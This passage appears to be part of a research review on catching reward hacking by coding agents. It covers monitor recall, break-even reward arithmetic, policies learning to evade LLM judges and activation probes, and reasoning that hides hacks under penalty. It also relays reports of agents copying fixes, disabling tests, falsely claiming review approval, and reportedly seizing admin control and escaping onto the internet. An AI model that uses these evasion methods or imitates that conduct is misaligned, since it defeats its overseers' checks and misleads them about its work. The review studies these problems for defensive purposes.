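A monitor can make up for some missing skill by comparing attempts. In TRACE, GPT-5.2's score rose from 45% to 63% when it judged several sessions together, and Opus 4.5's rose by 34 points when it judged sessions in groups of ten. Monitors also became much better at identifying the kind of hack when they judged five sessions at a time, but judging ten at a time brought little further improvement.

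GRPO already produces groups of attempts that a monitor can compare, because the policy attempts each task many times. Attempts at the same task should be easier to compare than the sessions in TRACE, which cover dozens of fields. For example, a monitor can be used to investigate why one attempt passed when 12 similar ones failed.

Comparison becomes less useful as hacking spreads. The monitors in TRACE named hacks more accurately when 90% of the attempts in a group were honest than when only 25% were. If a policy uses a hack in most of its attempts, the monitor has few honest ones to compare them with. The monitor therefore has the best chance of catching a hack while it is still rare.

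Simple rules can catch known hacks better than a language model can. Kezendirane wrote two rules for the two known ways to cheat in the office task. They caught all 14 attempts and flagged one of the 35 honest failures. But they missed every run with extra orders because neither rule covered that exploit.

Additional relevant evidence does not always help a monitor. Kezendirane gave the monitors a list of what each action had changed, in addition to the log of actions. With the instructions that listed known cheats, the 8B Llama then caught 13 cheating attempts instead of 10, but it also flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. Gemini still raised one false alarm, but it caught six attempts instead of 10.

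A monitor needs to understand less if it can run the code on new tests. Gabor and colleagues held back up to 30% of the tests for each problem. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another seven hacks either passed the hidden tests too or failed some of the visible ones.

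Hidden tests therefore flagged half of the known hacks, and half of the solutions they flagged were hacks. They also won't catch an agent that copied a correct fix. They are more useful as one source of evidence for a monitor than as a replacement for one.

A probe reads the policy's internal activations, so it doesn't need to understand the code. *HACKTRACE* (2026) provides 173,561 labelled coding sessions for training such a monitor. The labels mark attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded, so the probe can learn to recognise the attempts. But a person or another monitor has to recognise hacks before they can be labelled, so the labels would omit any kind of hack that nobody has recognised.

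Developers can also reduce the number of hacks a monitor has to catch. In *Truthgate*, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. When the researchers told it that an AI reviewer would check the full session for cheating, it cheated on eight. Sonnet had already finished training, though, and a model still in training that earns reward for successful hacks might learn to ignore the warning.

### Reading the policy's reasoning

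The policy's written reasoning is probably the greatest help to a weaker monitor. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass the checks on command-line tasks without doing the work, and collected 3,632 hacks from 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then judged three versions of each hack. The table gives its recall at a false-positive rate of 5%.

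| What the monitor could read | Recall |
|---|---|
| Actions, results and full reasoning | 82% |
| Actions, results and reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 44% |

GPT-5.4 was also one of the three policies, so this monitor was about as capable as the models it monitored. It still missed more than half of the hacks when it could not read the reasoning. A monitor can therefore miss many hacks even when it is as skilled as the policy, and a weaker monitor that sees the reasoning might outperform a stronger one that does not.

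Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit. Models instructed to hack probably write about it more openly than a policy that discovers a hack during RL. The honest runs also seem to have kept their reasoning in all three comparisons, since their average suspicion score never changed. Removing the reasoning from the honest runs too would have made the comparison fairer and might have changed the recall figures.

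The results also varied between policies. When GPT-5.4 monitored using only actions and results, its AUC was 0.88 on Gemini's hacks, 0.93 on Claude's and 0.95 on its own. A copy of the policy is evidently not always a lenient monitor, although Opus 4.5 missed most of the hacks it had written for TRACE.

RL can change how much a model's reasoning reveals, even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used GRPO to train separate copies of two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and mixtures of these. The reward depended only on the correctness and format of the answer.

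To measure how informative the reasoning was, they mostly added hints to test questions. A 32-billion-parameter model then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of influenced answers identified} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}$$

A monitor that gets 80% of each group right scores 0.64, and one that guesses scores 0.25. The table gives the change in this score, averaged over the two models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

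| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

On average, the reasoning became more informative in every case, mostly in the early steps. Part of the early gain may be luck, because the researchers used the best score from that period. The averages also hide some losses. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on science, its reasoning on code questions became much less informative.

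These results are mildly encouraging for a policy that trains mostly on code. But the correlation between task performance and informative reasoning was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others, so a policy can become a much better programmer without becoming any easier to monitor. Instruction-following practice helped even when it came after the other training.

The smaller model's reasoning was less informative after training on harder mathematics problems. Its average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 after medium ones and 0.21 after hard ones. Both models' reasoning was also less informative on harder test questions. If the policy's lead over its monitor is greatest on hard tasks, those are the tasks where the monitor most needs the reasoning, but the reasoning may also be least helpful there.

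The rising scores are also somewhat hard to interpret. As they rose, the models' answers tended to depend more on the question and less on the written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by paying closer attention to the question, including the hint, while its reasoning is only a plausible account of the answer. To check this, they altered the conclusion of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the scores for the larger model, but agreed less well for the smaller one outside mathematics.

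Spotting the influence of a hint on an exam question is also far easier than following a coding agent through hundreds of commands. No monitor affected the reward in these experiments. When a monitor does affect the reward, the policy may learn to get past it. Wong and colleagues found that basic tricks, such as comments that make a hack look harmless, can fool an LLM judge.

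## What happens when a policy is trained against a monitor with a weak spot?

When a monitor's verdict affects the reward, each hack it misses makes similar hacks more likely. A kind of hack that the monitor often misses can therefore spread until it makes up most of the hacking. If that happens, the monitor's average recall before training is a poor guide to its recall afterward.

### When hacking pays

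Wong and colleagues gave their policy programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the official tests with its own. Code that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3.0, and a flag from the monitor cost 3.0. A successful hack therefore earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. For a monitor with recall *R* and false-positive rate *f*, and a policy that honestly solves a share *p* of the problems, the average rewards are:

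$$\text{hack} = 3.5 - 3R, \qquad \text{honest attempt} = 0.5 + 3p - 3f$$

At 90% recall, a hack earns 0.8 on average. The policy was solving about 35% of the problems when hacking broke out, so with a 10% false-positive rate an honest attempt earns about 1.25, and honesty pays better. The two are equal when:

$$R = 1 - p + f$$

With these numbers, hacking pays once recall falls below 75%.

The required recall depends on the policy as well as the monitor. At the start of training, the policy solved only 20% of the problems, so the break-even recall was 90%. For a problem the policy cannot solve at all, the formula gives a recall above 100%. Even a perfect monitor then gives the policy no reason to fail honestly rather than hack, because a caught hack still earns the 0.5 for compiling.

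The size of the penalty matters too. If the penalty for a flag is only 1.5, a hack that the monitor always catches still scores 2.0, compared with 1.4 for an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues found that penalties this light did not reduce hacking at all. A penalty of 6.0 lowers the break-even recall to about 43%, but it also punishes every false alarm more heavily. When they used a probe and scaled this heavier penalty to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, with the policy giving answers that solved nothing but avoided the penalty.

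### One weak kind of hack among ten

Suppose a policy can use ten kinds of hack and at first uses them equally often. The monitor catches nine of them 94.4% of the time and the tenth only 50% of the time. Its average recall is 90%, so the average hack earns 0.8, less than the 1.25 for an honest attempt. But the tenth kind earns 2.0, while each of the others earns about 0.67. Training therefore makes the tenth kind more common and the others rarer. The table shows how recall falls even though the monitor never changes.

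| Share of hacks that are of the weak kind | Monitor's recall | Average reward for a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 72% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 54% | 1.87 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.00 |

A monitor that catches every kind of hack 80% of the time would do better here, despite its lower average catch rate. With the same false-positive rate, each kind of hack would earn 1.1, so hacking would not increase the policy's reward.

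The arithmetic is the same whether the monitor lacks the skill to recognise the tenth kind or merely trusts some feature of it.

### Which weak spots a policy finds

A weak spot does no harm if the policy never tries the hack. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much this matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a language model judging whether each answer matched the known one. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer, and the researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind. For each pattern they calculated its exposure, the number of undeserved rewards it should earn per training step:

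$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times m$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts per step (256), *p* is the share of the starting policy's attempts that use the pattern, and *m* is the share of those attempts that the judge accepts. A pattern that appears in 1% of attempts and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5. A pattern that appears in 4% of attempts and is accepted 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1, so the policy should learn it first.

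The policy adopted at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it adopted was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, so an audit of the judge alone would have picked the wrong pattern in the other six.

The patterns were artificially common in these runs. The original policy used one of them in 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its supervised training, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. In three runs without this step, the policy took up none of them. Six later runs were more realistic, with two patterns making up 3 to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure predicted which pattern the policy took up first in all six.

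A judge that is better on ordinary answers can have the worse weak spot. One judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers trained it from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns much more often, which probably explains the similar result that Huang and colleagues found earlier.

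When the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, the policy started exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight tries. Rewards are rarer on these problems, so an accepted hack gets a larger advantage under GRPO. In a group of eight, the advantage is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of attempts and about 0.7 if it accepts 64%.

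If this holds for coding agents, a local capability gap could be dangerous in two ways. A policy that has become a much better programmer may attempt hacks it could not have written before, and the monitor may miss those hacks more often. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and the patterns they studied took no skill to produce.

### How easily a policy discovers and exploits a bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the weak spot themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one language model scores an answer for quality and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has some irrelevant feature. They record the two scores separately, so they can see when the policy's answers start to gain the bonus but lose quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four features (particular words, phrases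 of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two sets of tasks, instruction-following and health questions.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. To explain the timing, the researchers divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor one did, using the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

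| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction-following | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking began sooner when the feature was already correlated with good answers. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so the feature becomes more common before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. If a monitor is lenient toward some feature of well-written code, the policy may find that weakness early. However, the pattern comes from six runs of one small model and could be partly due to the particular features chosen.

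A policy can discover a bias without quickly learning to exploit it fully. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the start of hacking. The fixed layout spread more slowly. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the layout in only 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. Raising the bonus to 1.0 or lowering it to 0.3 did not noticeably change how fast the layout spread. So a hack that is hard for the policy to carry out spreads slowly even when the bonus is large, though this protection would weaken as the policy's skills improve.

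The bias could lower scores by more than training had raised them. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with one.

Hacking of this kind is also easier to see across a whole run than in one answer. Monitors that judged each step separately detected no hacking in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early answers with later ones detected it in all six, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average.

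### Training against real judges and probes

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three environments against existing judges and probes, without planting a weak spot in the monitor. They repeated each setup ten times with the training data in a different order. In the coding environment, a run lasted 400 steps of 256 attempts each. The policy wrote no reasoning, so a judge could evaluate only its answers. The researchers counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions or if the answers collapsed.

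Even with a penalty for attempts that the main judge or the probe flagged, most runs ended in hacking. The monitors' accuracy before training partly explains this. The last column of the table shows the break-even formula's result for each monitor, assuming the policy solves 35% of the problems.

| Monitor | Recall before training | False-positive rate | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 75% |
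| Qwen3 235B (main judge) | 67% | 3.5% | 69% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 70% |

Hacking earned high rewards from the start when the policy was trained against the probe. The main judge was close to the break-even point, so even a small loss of recall would have made hacking worthwhile, and the loss was large. In three runs the researchers examined closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training as the policy learned to evade it.

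A judge's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would hold up during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate at the start, but the policy could solve 19.4% of the test problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy, though four judges are too few to establish a rule. Reasoning before rating made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

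The researchers also built artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but randomly gave the wrong verdict some of the time. The ones with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. By the break-even formula, the 70% monitor should have failed to deter hacking, since a hack earns 1.4 on average and an honest attempt 0.65. But a policy can learn to exploit a real monitor because it repeats its mistakes, while random errors have no pattern to learn.

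The result for the 70% monitor also shows a limit of the formula, which compares average rewards as if the policy had already found both options. In training, the policy has to find the hack before it can learn how much reward it earns. In one run, the researchers made the probe so sensitive that it initially flagged about 60% of attempts. All of these flags were false alarms, and hacking never emerged.

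Easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. With no monitor, all ten runs ended in hacking when the policy could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only six did when it could solve 49%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it. This fits the formula, in which each extra percentage point of honest success lowers the required recall by one percentage point.

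Dropping flagged attempts from the update is gentler than penalizing them, and it can fail even with perfect labels. Hacking emerged in four of ten runs in which the researchers removed every successful hack. Some of the remaining attempts replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, so they still earned the full reward. The policy learned from these attempts to replace the tests.

The other two environments had subtler loopholes. In one, the policy answered patients' questions and earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, which encouraged it to invent them. The researchers flagged attempts more readily, used easier tasks, and switched to a stronger judge for the biographies. Hacking was then 23 percentage points lower than with no monitor in the medical environment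 and 86 points lower in the biographies. A probe with similar improvements reduced hacking in the biographies by only 9 points. It caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during RL.

### A probe's score as a reward or as a training loss

Developers can use a probe's score in two ways during training. They can lower the reward of a suspicious attempt, as Wong and colleagues did, or they can add the score directly to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, set out the difference. If *c* is the probe's score for an attempt, the effect of a small change in the weights *θ* on the average score has two parts:

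$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}\big[c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{attempt})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, c\big]$$

The first part changes how likely the policy is to produce each attempt. The second alters the activations that the probe reads, which changes an attempt's score even when its text stays the same. A penalty on the reward uses only the first part, while a loss that includes the score uses both, so the model can improve its probe score without changing what it writes.

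In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared the two uses in coding. Their policy, GPT-OSS-20B, almost never hacked before RL but often did afterwards. They built the monitors in advance by having another model write examples of hacking and honest work, then recording the original policy's activations as it read them. One monitor, RET, condenses the activations so far into a few numbers and scores those. The others are a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and a simpler score based on the average difference in activations between hacking and honest text.

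The researchers trained the policy three times in each setup for 720 steps. They then had the trained policies read 278 known hacks to see whether the unchanged monitors still flagged the hacks.

| Use of the score | Monitor | Hacking during training | Known hacks flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | RET | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| Reward | Linear probe | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
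| Loss | RET | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |
| Loss | RET with a linear output | Suppression failed in one run | None |
| Loss | Linear probe | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |
| Loss | Average difference | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |

With the loss version of RET, hacking stayed low for roughly the first 300 steps, so a shorter experiment could have made the method look successful. Hacking stayed low to the end in two runs of RET with a linear output, but the monitor had stopped working in both, so a lack of flags would not have been evidence that the policy was honest.

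With the loss version of RET, words in hacking passages still scored higher than other words almost every time (an AUC of 0.99), but their scores fell below the alarm threshold. Fel and colleagues also found that training through the probe's score badly degraded the original detector, even when the training suppressed hacking, but that a newly fitted linear probe could detect hacking again. Updating the monitor might therefore repair much of the damage.

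Using the score only as a reward is safer in both studies, but Wong and colleagues found that it doesn't always protect the probe. In their coding runs, the policy first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later the policy's activations also shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's activations. The shift was concentrated around the layer that the probe read.

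The monitors' initial quality may explain the disagreement. Before any training against it, RET flagged every hacked response in a test set and 14 of 275 others, whereas the probe used by Wong and colleagues missed about half the hacks. If a monitor catches nearly everything, hacking is rarely rewarded, so the policy has few successful hacks to build on. But monitor quality can't fully explain the disagreement. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from their own environment, and it prevented hacking, yet the activations still shifted when they trained with the data in a new order.

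RET also had an easier task than most monitors would, because its training examples covered the same three exploits that the policy's instructions described. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with an unanticipated exploit.

### Adaptation or missing skill

The main judge in the coding experiments came from the same model family as the policy and was far larger. It was almost certainly the better programmer, but it still failed. The loophole stayed the same throughout, and the judge caught two-thirds of such hacks before training. So these results show a policy adapting to a judge's quirks. They do not show that the judge lacked a coding skill, so they are not evidence that a local capability gap defeats monitoring.

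Some of these quirks are common to many judges. Wong and colleagues tested the hacks from the three runs on judges not used in training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, compared with 43% for the judge used in training. The estimates are rough, and the true loss for GLM 5.1 is probably between 12% and 48%. Still, a developer who replaced the monitor late in training would probably recover only part of the lost accuracy.

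A judge can also have a skill and not use it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against judges that answered only yes or no. One judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A model of that size can do this sum, but it can't work through the steps when it has to answer in one word.

Wang mainly wanted to know whether hacking depends on the judge's own accuracy or on its lead over the policy. The experiment paired two policies with eight judges in 12 combinations. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge monitored a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and in another, a 7-billion-parameter judge monitored a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The smaller judge had the larger lead, but its own policy fooled it about 3.5 times sooner.

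Across all 12 pairings, policies fooled the more accurate judges less (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be due to chance. But the two measures overlap so much that Wang could not formally separate them with only 12 pairings. In 11 of the pairings the judge was at least as large as the policy, and in the other the two were about equally good at the problems. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case that matters most here, a policy clearly better than its monitor at the task. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues on a judge weaker than the policy, in which making the judge even weaker sped up hacking. That could be because the judge lacked skill or because it was easier to mislead.

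A better experiment would change the monitor's coding skill and keep everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could make two monitors from one general model. They would train one on coding with RL until it coded as well as the policy, and give the other the same amount of RL in an unrelated field, chosen so that the two monitors had equal overall scores. They would then use tasks with planted hacks to train copies of the policy against each monitor, and other copies with no monitor. Some hacks should be obvious, and others should take programming knowledge to recognise.

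Afterwards, both monitors would judge the hacks from every run, along with plain versions of the same hacks. To make the plain versions, the comments and explanatory text would be removed and the code rewritten in a standard style without changing what it does. The two explanations predict different results for the monitor without coding practice.

| Test of the monitor without coding practice | If it lacks the skill | If the policy has adapted to it |
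|---|---|---|
| Hacks from policies trained with no monitor | Misses many more than the coding monitor does | Does about as well as the coding monitor |
| Hacks from policies trained against it, in plain form | Still misses them | Catches most of them |

Wong and colleagues gave the hacks to a different judge, but this can't settle why the first judge missed them. A second judge might catch a hack because it is a better programmer or because it doesn't share the first judge's quirks.

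Both explanations could be partly right, and the plain versions would help measure each. Suppose the monitor without coding practice catches 40% of the hacks as written and 65% of the plain versions, while the coding monitor catches 90% of the plain versions. About 25 points of the shortfall would then come from how the hacks are written and 25 from the first monitor's lack of coding skill. The rewriting would have to preserve the hack exactly, since simplifying the hack itself could make it easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to the policy's habits.

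The experiment would need modest compute for a small policy. Each run by Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so ten runs in each of the three conditions would take about 240 to 360 hours, plus the time to train the two monitors.

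## What do reports from real coding agents show?

In the training experiments, researchers chose the loophole, so they knew which hacks to look for. Companies and outside auditors don't have that advantage with real coding agents, but their reports show what capable agents do on realistic work. A report would be strong evidence that capability gaps undermine monitoring if it showed that the exploit took specialised skill, that the monitor lacked that skill, and that overall scores gave no warning. Most public reports show only whether the exploit took specialised skill.

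The right fix for an incident also depends on its cause. If the reward is faulty, almost any capable policy trained on the task would eventually take the shortcut, and developers can fix the task. If the policy has learned a general readiness to cheat, which persists even on tasks where cheating earns nothing, developers have to change the training. If the monitor lacks the skill to recognise the exploit, developers need a better monitor. One incident can involve all three causes, because the first two explain why a policy cheats and the third explains why nobody stops it.

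### Exploits that took specialised skill

The clearest example comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a coding agent from Kimi K2.5, an open model. In some training tasks, an agent had deleted a feature from a working code base, and the policy had to rebuild it so that the original tests passed. The deletion sometimes left traces. In one task, the policy worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code's design from it. In another, it reconstructed a software library's interface from compiled code. Cursor says these workarounds became more sophisticated as the policy became more skilled.

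Many working programmers would struggle to carry out either hack, yet Cursor caught both with what it calls "agentic monitoring tools". Recognising the hacks probably took less skill than performing them. If an agent is supposed to write a feature and starts decoding a cache file instead, a monitor can flag the odd behaviour without understanding the decoding. But Cursor can describe only the hacks it found, so we can't tell from this example how many it missed.

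Gui tested whether models look for leaked answers when there are none to find. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents had no network access and could not change any files, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code. Most agents started honestly and began searching for leaked answers when they got stuck. While working on a timing bug in Linux, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark made from an old copy of the project. It then looked for the fix in the project's history, git's raw storage, the network and the rest of the disk.

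Models tended to make more of these searches on harder tasks. None of the eight models in the main comparison did so when the task was to correct an email address or add a file-type label. The models also differed greatly. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched git's raw storage in six of the ten tasks in the second half, and Kimi K2.7 Code in none. Kimi K2.7 Code is a coding specialist, so extensive practice at coding doesn't necessarily make a model search this way.

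Gui identified the searches from the agents' commands and did not test a monitor. The commands are rare in everyday work, but git's public manual covers them, so a current general-purpose model can probably identify what they do. Judging why an agent used them may be harder.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) relays OpenAI's account of models that exploited an internal software-management system during training. The models first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI didn't notice for more than two months, until the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI then closed the holes and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

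These exploits clearly took skill in computer security. But it is unclear whether a monitor saw the activity and misjudged it or no monitor was watching that system. Only a misjudgement could be evidence that the monitor lacked a skill, because even a more skilled monitor can't catch activity it isn't shown.

### Cheating that took little skill

Much of the cheating in these reports is easy to do and to recognise. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. The auditor, an AI agent, read each task and the full run but did not see whether the run had passed. By the auditor's count, Claude had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. It had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's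 history in 9%.

Jain then removed the later history and restricted internet access, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This 14-point drop is much smaller than the audit might suggest. If 63% of the successes were copied, they made up about 55 points of the original score. Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it copied in this setting.

The same model behaved almost perfectly in Gui's tests. It was flagged only once, for looking at the installed software during a task about a build system, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Gui would have counted even a failed attempt to go online, so the blocked network alone doesn't explain the difference. The tasks, instructions and effort settings also differed, and Jain found that a model tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. How often a model cheats in one setting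 therefore poorly predicts how often it will cheat in another.

Zhang used a language model to judge 8,600 sessions from ordinary use. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. The judge looked for overselling, in which an agent exaggerates its success, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

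| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In severe cases, agents misbehaved in ways that take no unusual programming skill. Some merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them anyway.

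Zhang designed the judge's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the true rates could be higher. The study can't show whether models that are better at programming misbehave more, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. The difference between the two collections could come from the users, the tasks or the models.

### Faulty rewards and a readiness to cheat

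Cursor's reward for an earlier model, Composer 1.5, was faulty in a simple way. Cursor trained the model on users' reactions to its work and could release an updated version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, models learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands, and to put off editing code by asking unnecessary questions. A model that makes no edit presumably can't lose reward for a bad one. The models needed no specialised skill for either behaviour, and a monitor could easily recognise both once someone thought to look.

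*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much hacking depends on loopholes that developers can close. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task could be done honestly, but the environment also allowed shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result. With stricter checks and less access to files, the average hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Most of the detected hacking therefore depended on weaknesses in the environment.

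But some models used the same loopholes far more than others. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Given the sample size, the true rates are probably 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training was mainly supervised, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL.

A learned readiness to cheat is the more likely explanation for this difference. A faulty environment can't explain it, because both models had the same one. However, Thaman does not attribute the gap to RL alone, because the models' post-training differed in other ways too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with RL but never hacked on the standard tasks, so other parts of post-training can apparently suppress the behaviour.

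Thaman's results for individual types of task are less reliable. Each model completed about 60 separately scored steps of each type, so a single hack should give a rate of about 1.7%, but the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3. The overall difference between V3 and R1-Zero is probably too large to depend on these details.

All 13 models hacked more on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but needed about twice as many steps to complete honestly. Sonnet 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. This fits the break-even formula for training against a monitor, in which the advantage of hacking grows as honest success becomes less likely. Cursor selected and created harder tasks as Composer 2.5 improved. This keeps a policy learning, but it also maintains the incentive to hack.

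Gui also favours the view that the readiness was learned, because the models searched for answers in an environment that leaked none. This is plausible, but Gui did not follow any model through training. Rogero describes a study that comes closer to doing so. In it, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. The model increasingly favoured what the grader would reward as training progressed.

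RL doesn't always produce such a habit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to make Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learn hacks through RL. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for hacks. One reason may be that finding an exploit takes some skill. Llama models were much worse at it, even when the researchers asked them to look for exploits.

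### When the reasoning reveals less

A monitor can also miss more hacks because the policy gives it fewer clues. Cheng quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty affected the model's written reasoning. As the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

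These figures allow a rough estimate of how the number of silent hacks changed. Suppose the policy produced 100 hacks at the start, of which about 11 were silent. If hacking rose by 26%, there would later be 126 hacks, and 36.4% of them, or about 46, would be silent. Silent hacks would have about quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features of the solutions rather than to confirmed hacks.

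In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why the mentions stopped. After such training, a monitor that relied on the reasoning would catch fewer hacks even if the policy had not become any better at programming. A drop in recall therefore doesn't by itself show that a capability gap has opened.

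Without such pressure, the reasoning often reveals the hack. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of hacks came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time. A monitor that looked only for such justifications would miss the other 28%.

### Did overall scores hide the problem?

Models with similar overall scores can behave very differently. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks and R1-Zero on 81.2%, but R1-Zero cheated more than 20 times as often. A developer who compared only their success rates would have missed this. However, a difference in how often two models cheat is not the same as a gap in one skill.

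Coding scores can also be a misleading measure of the skill gap. Jain tested several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages, first in the usual environment and then in the strict one.

| Model | Usual environment | Strict environment |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

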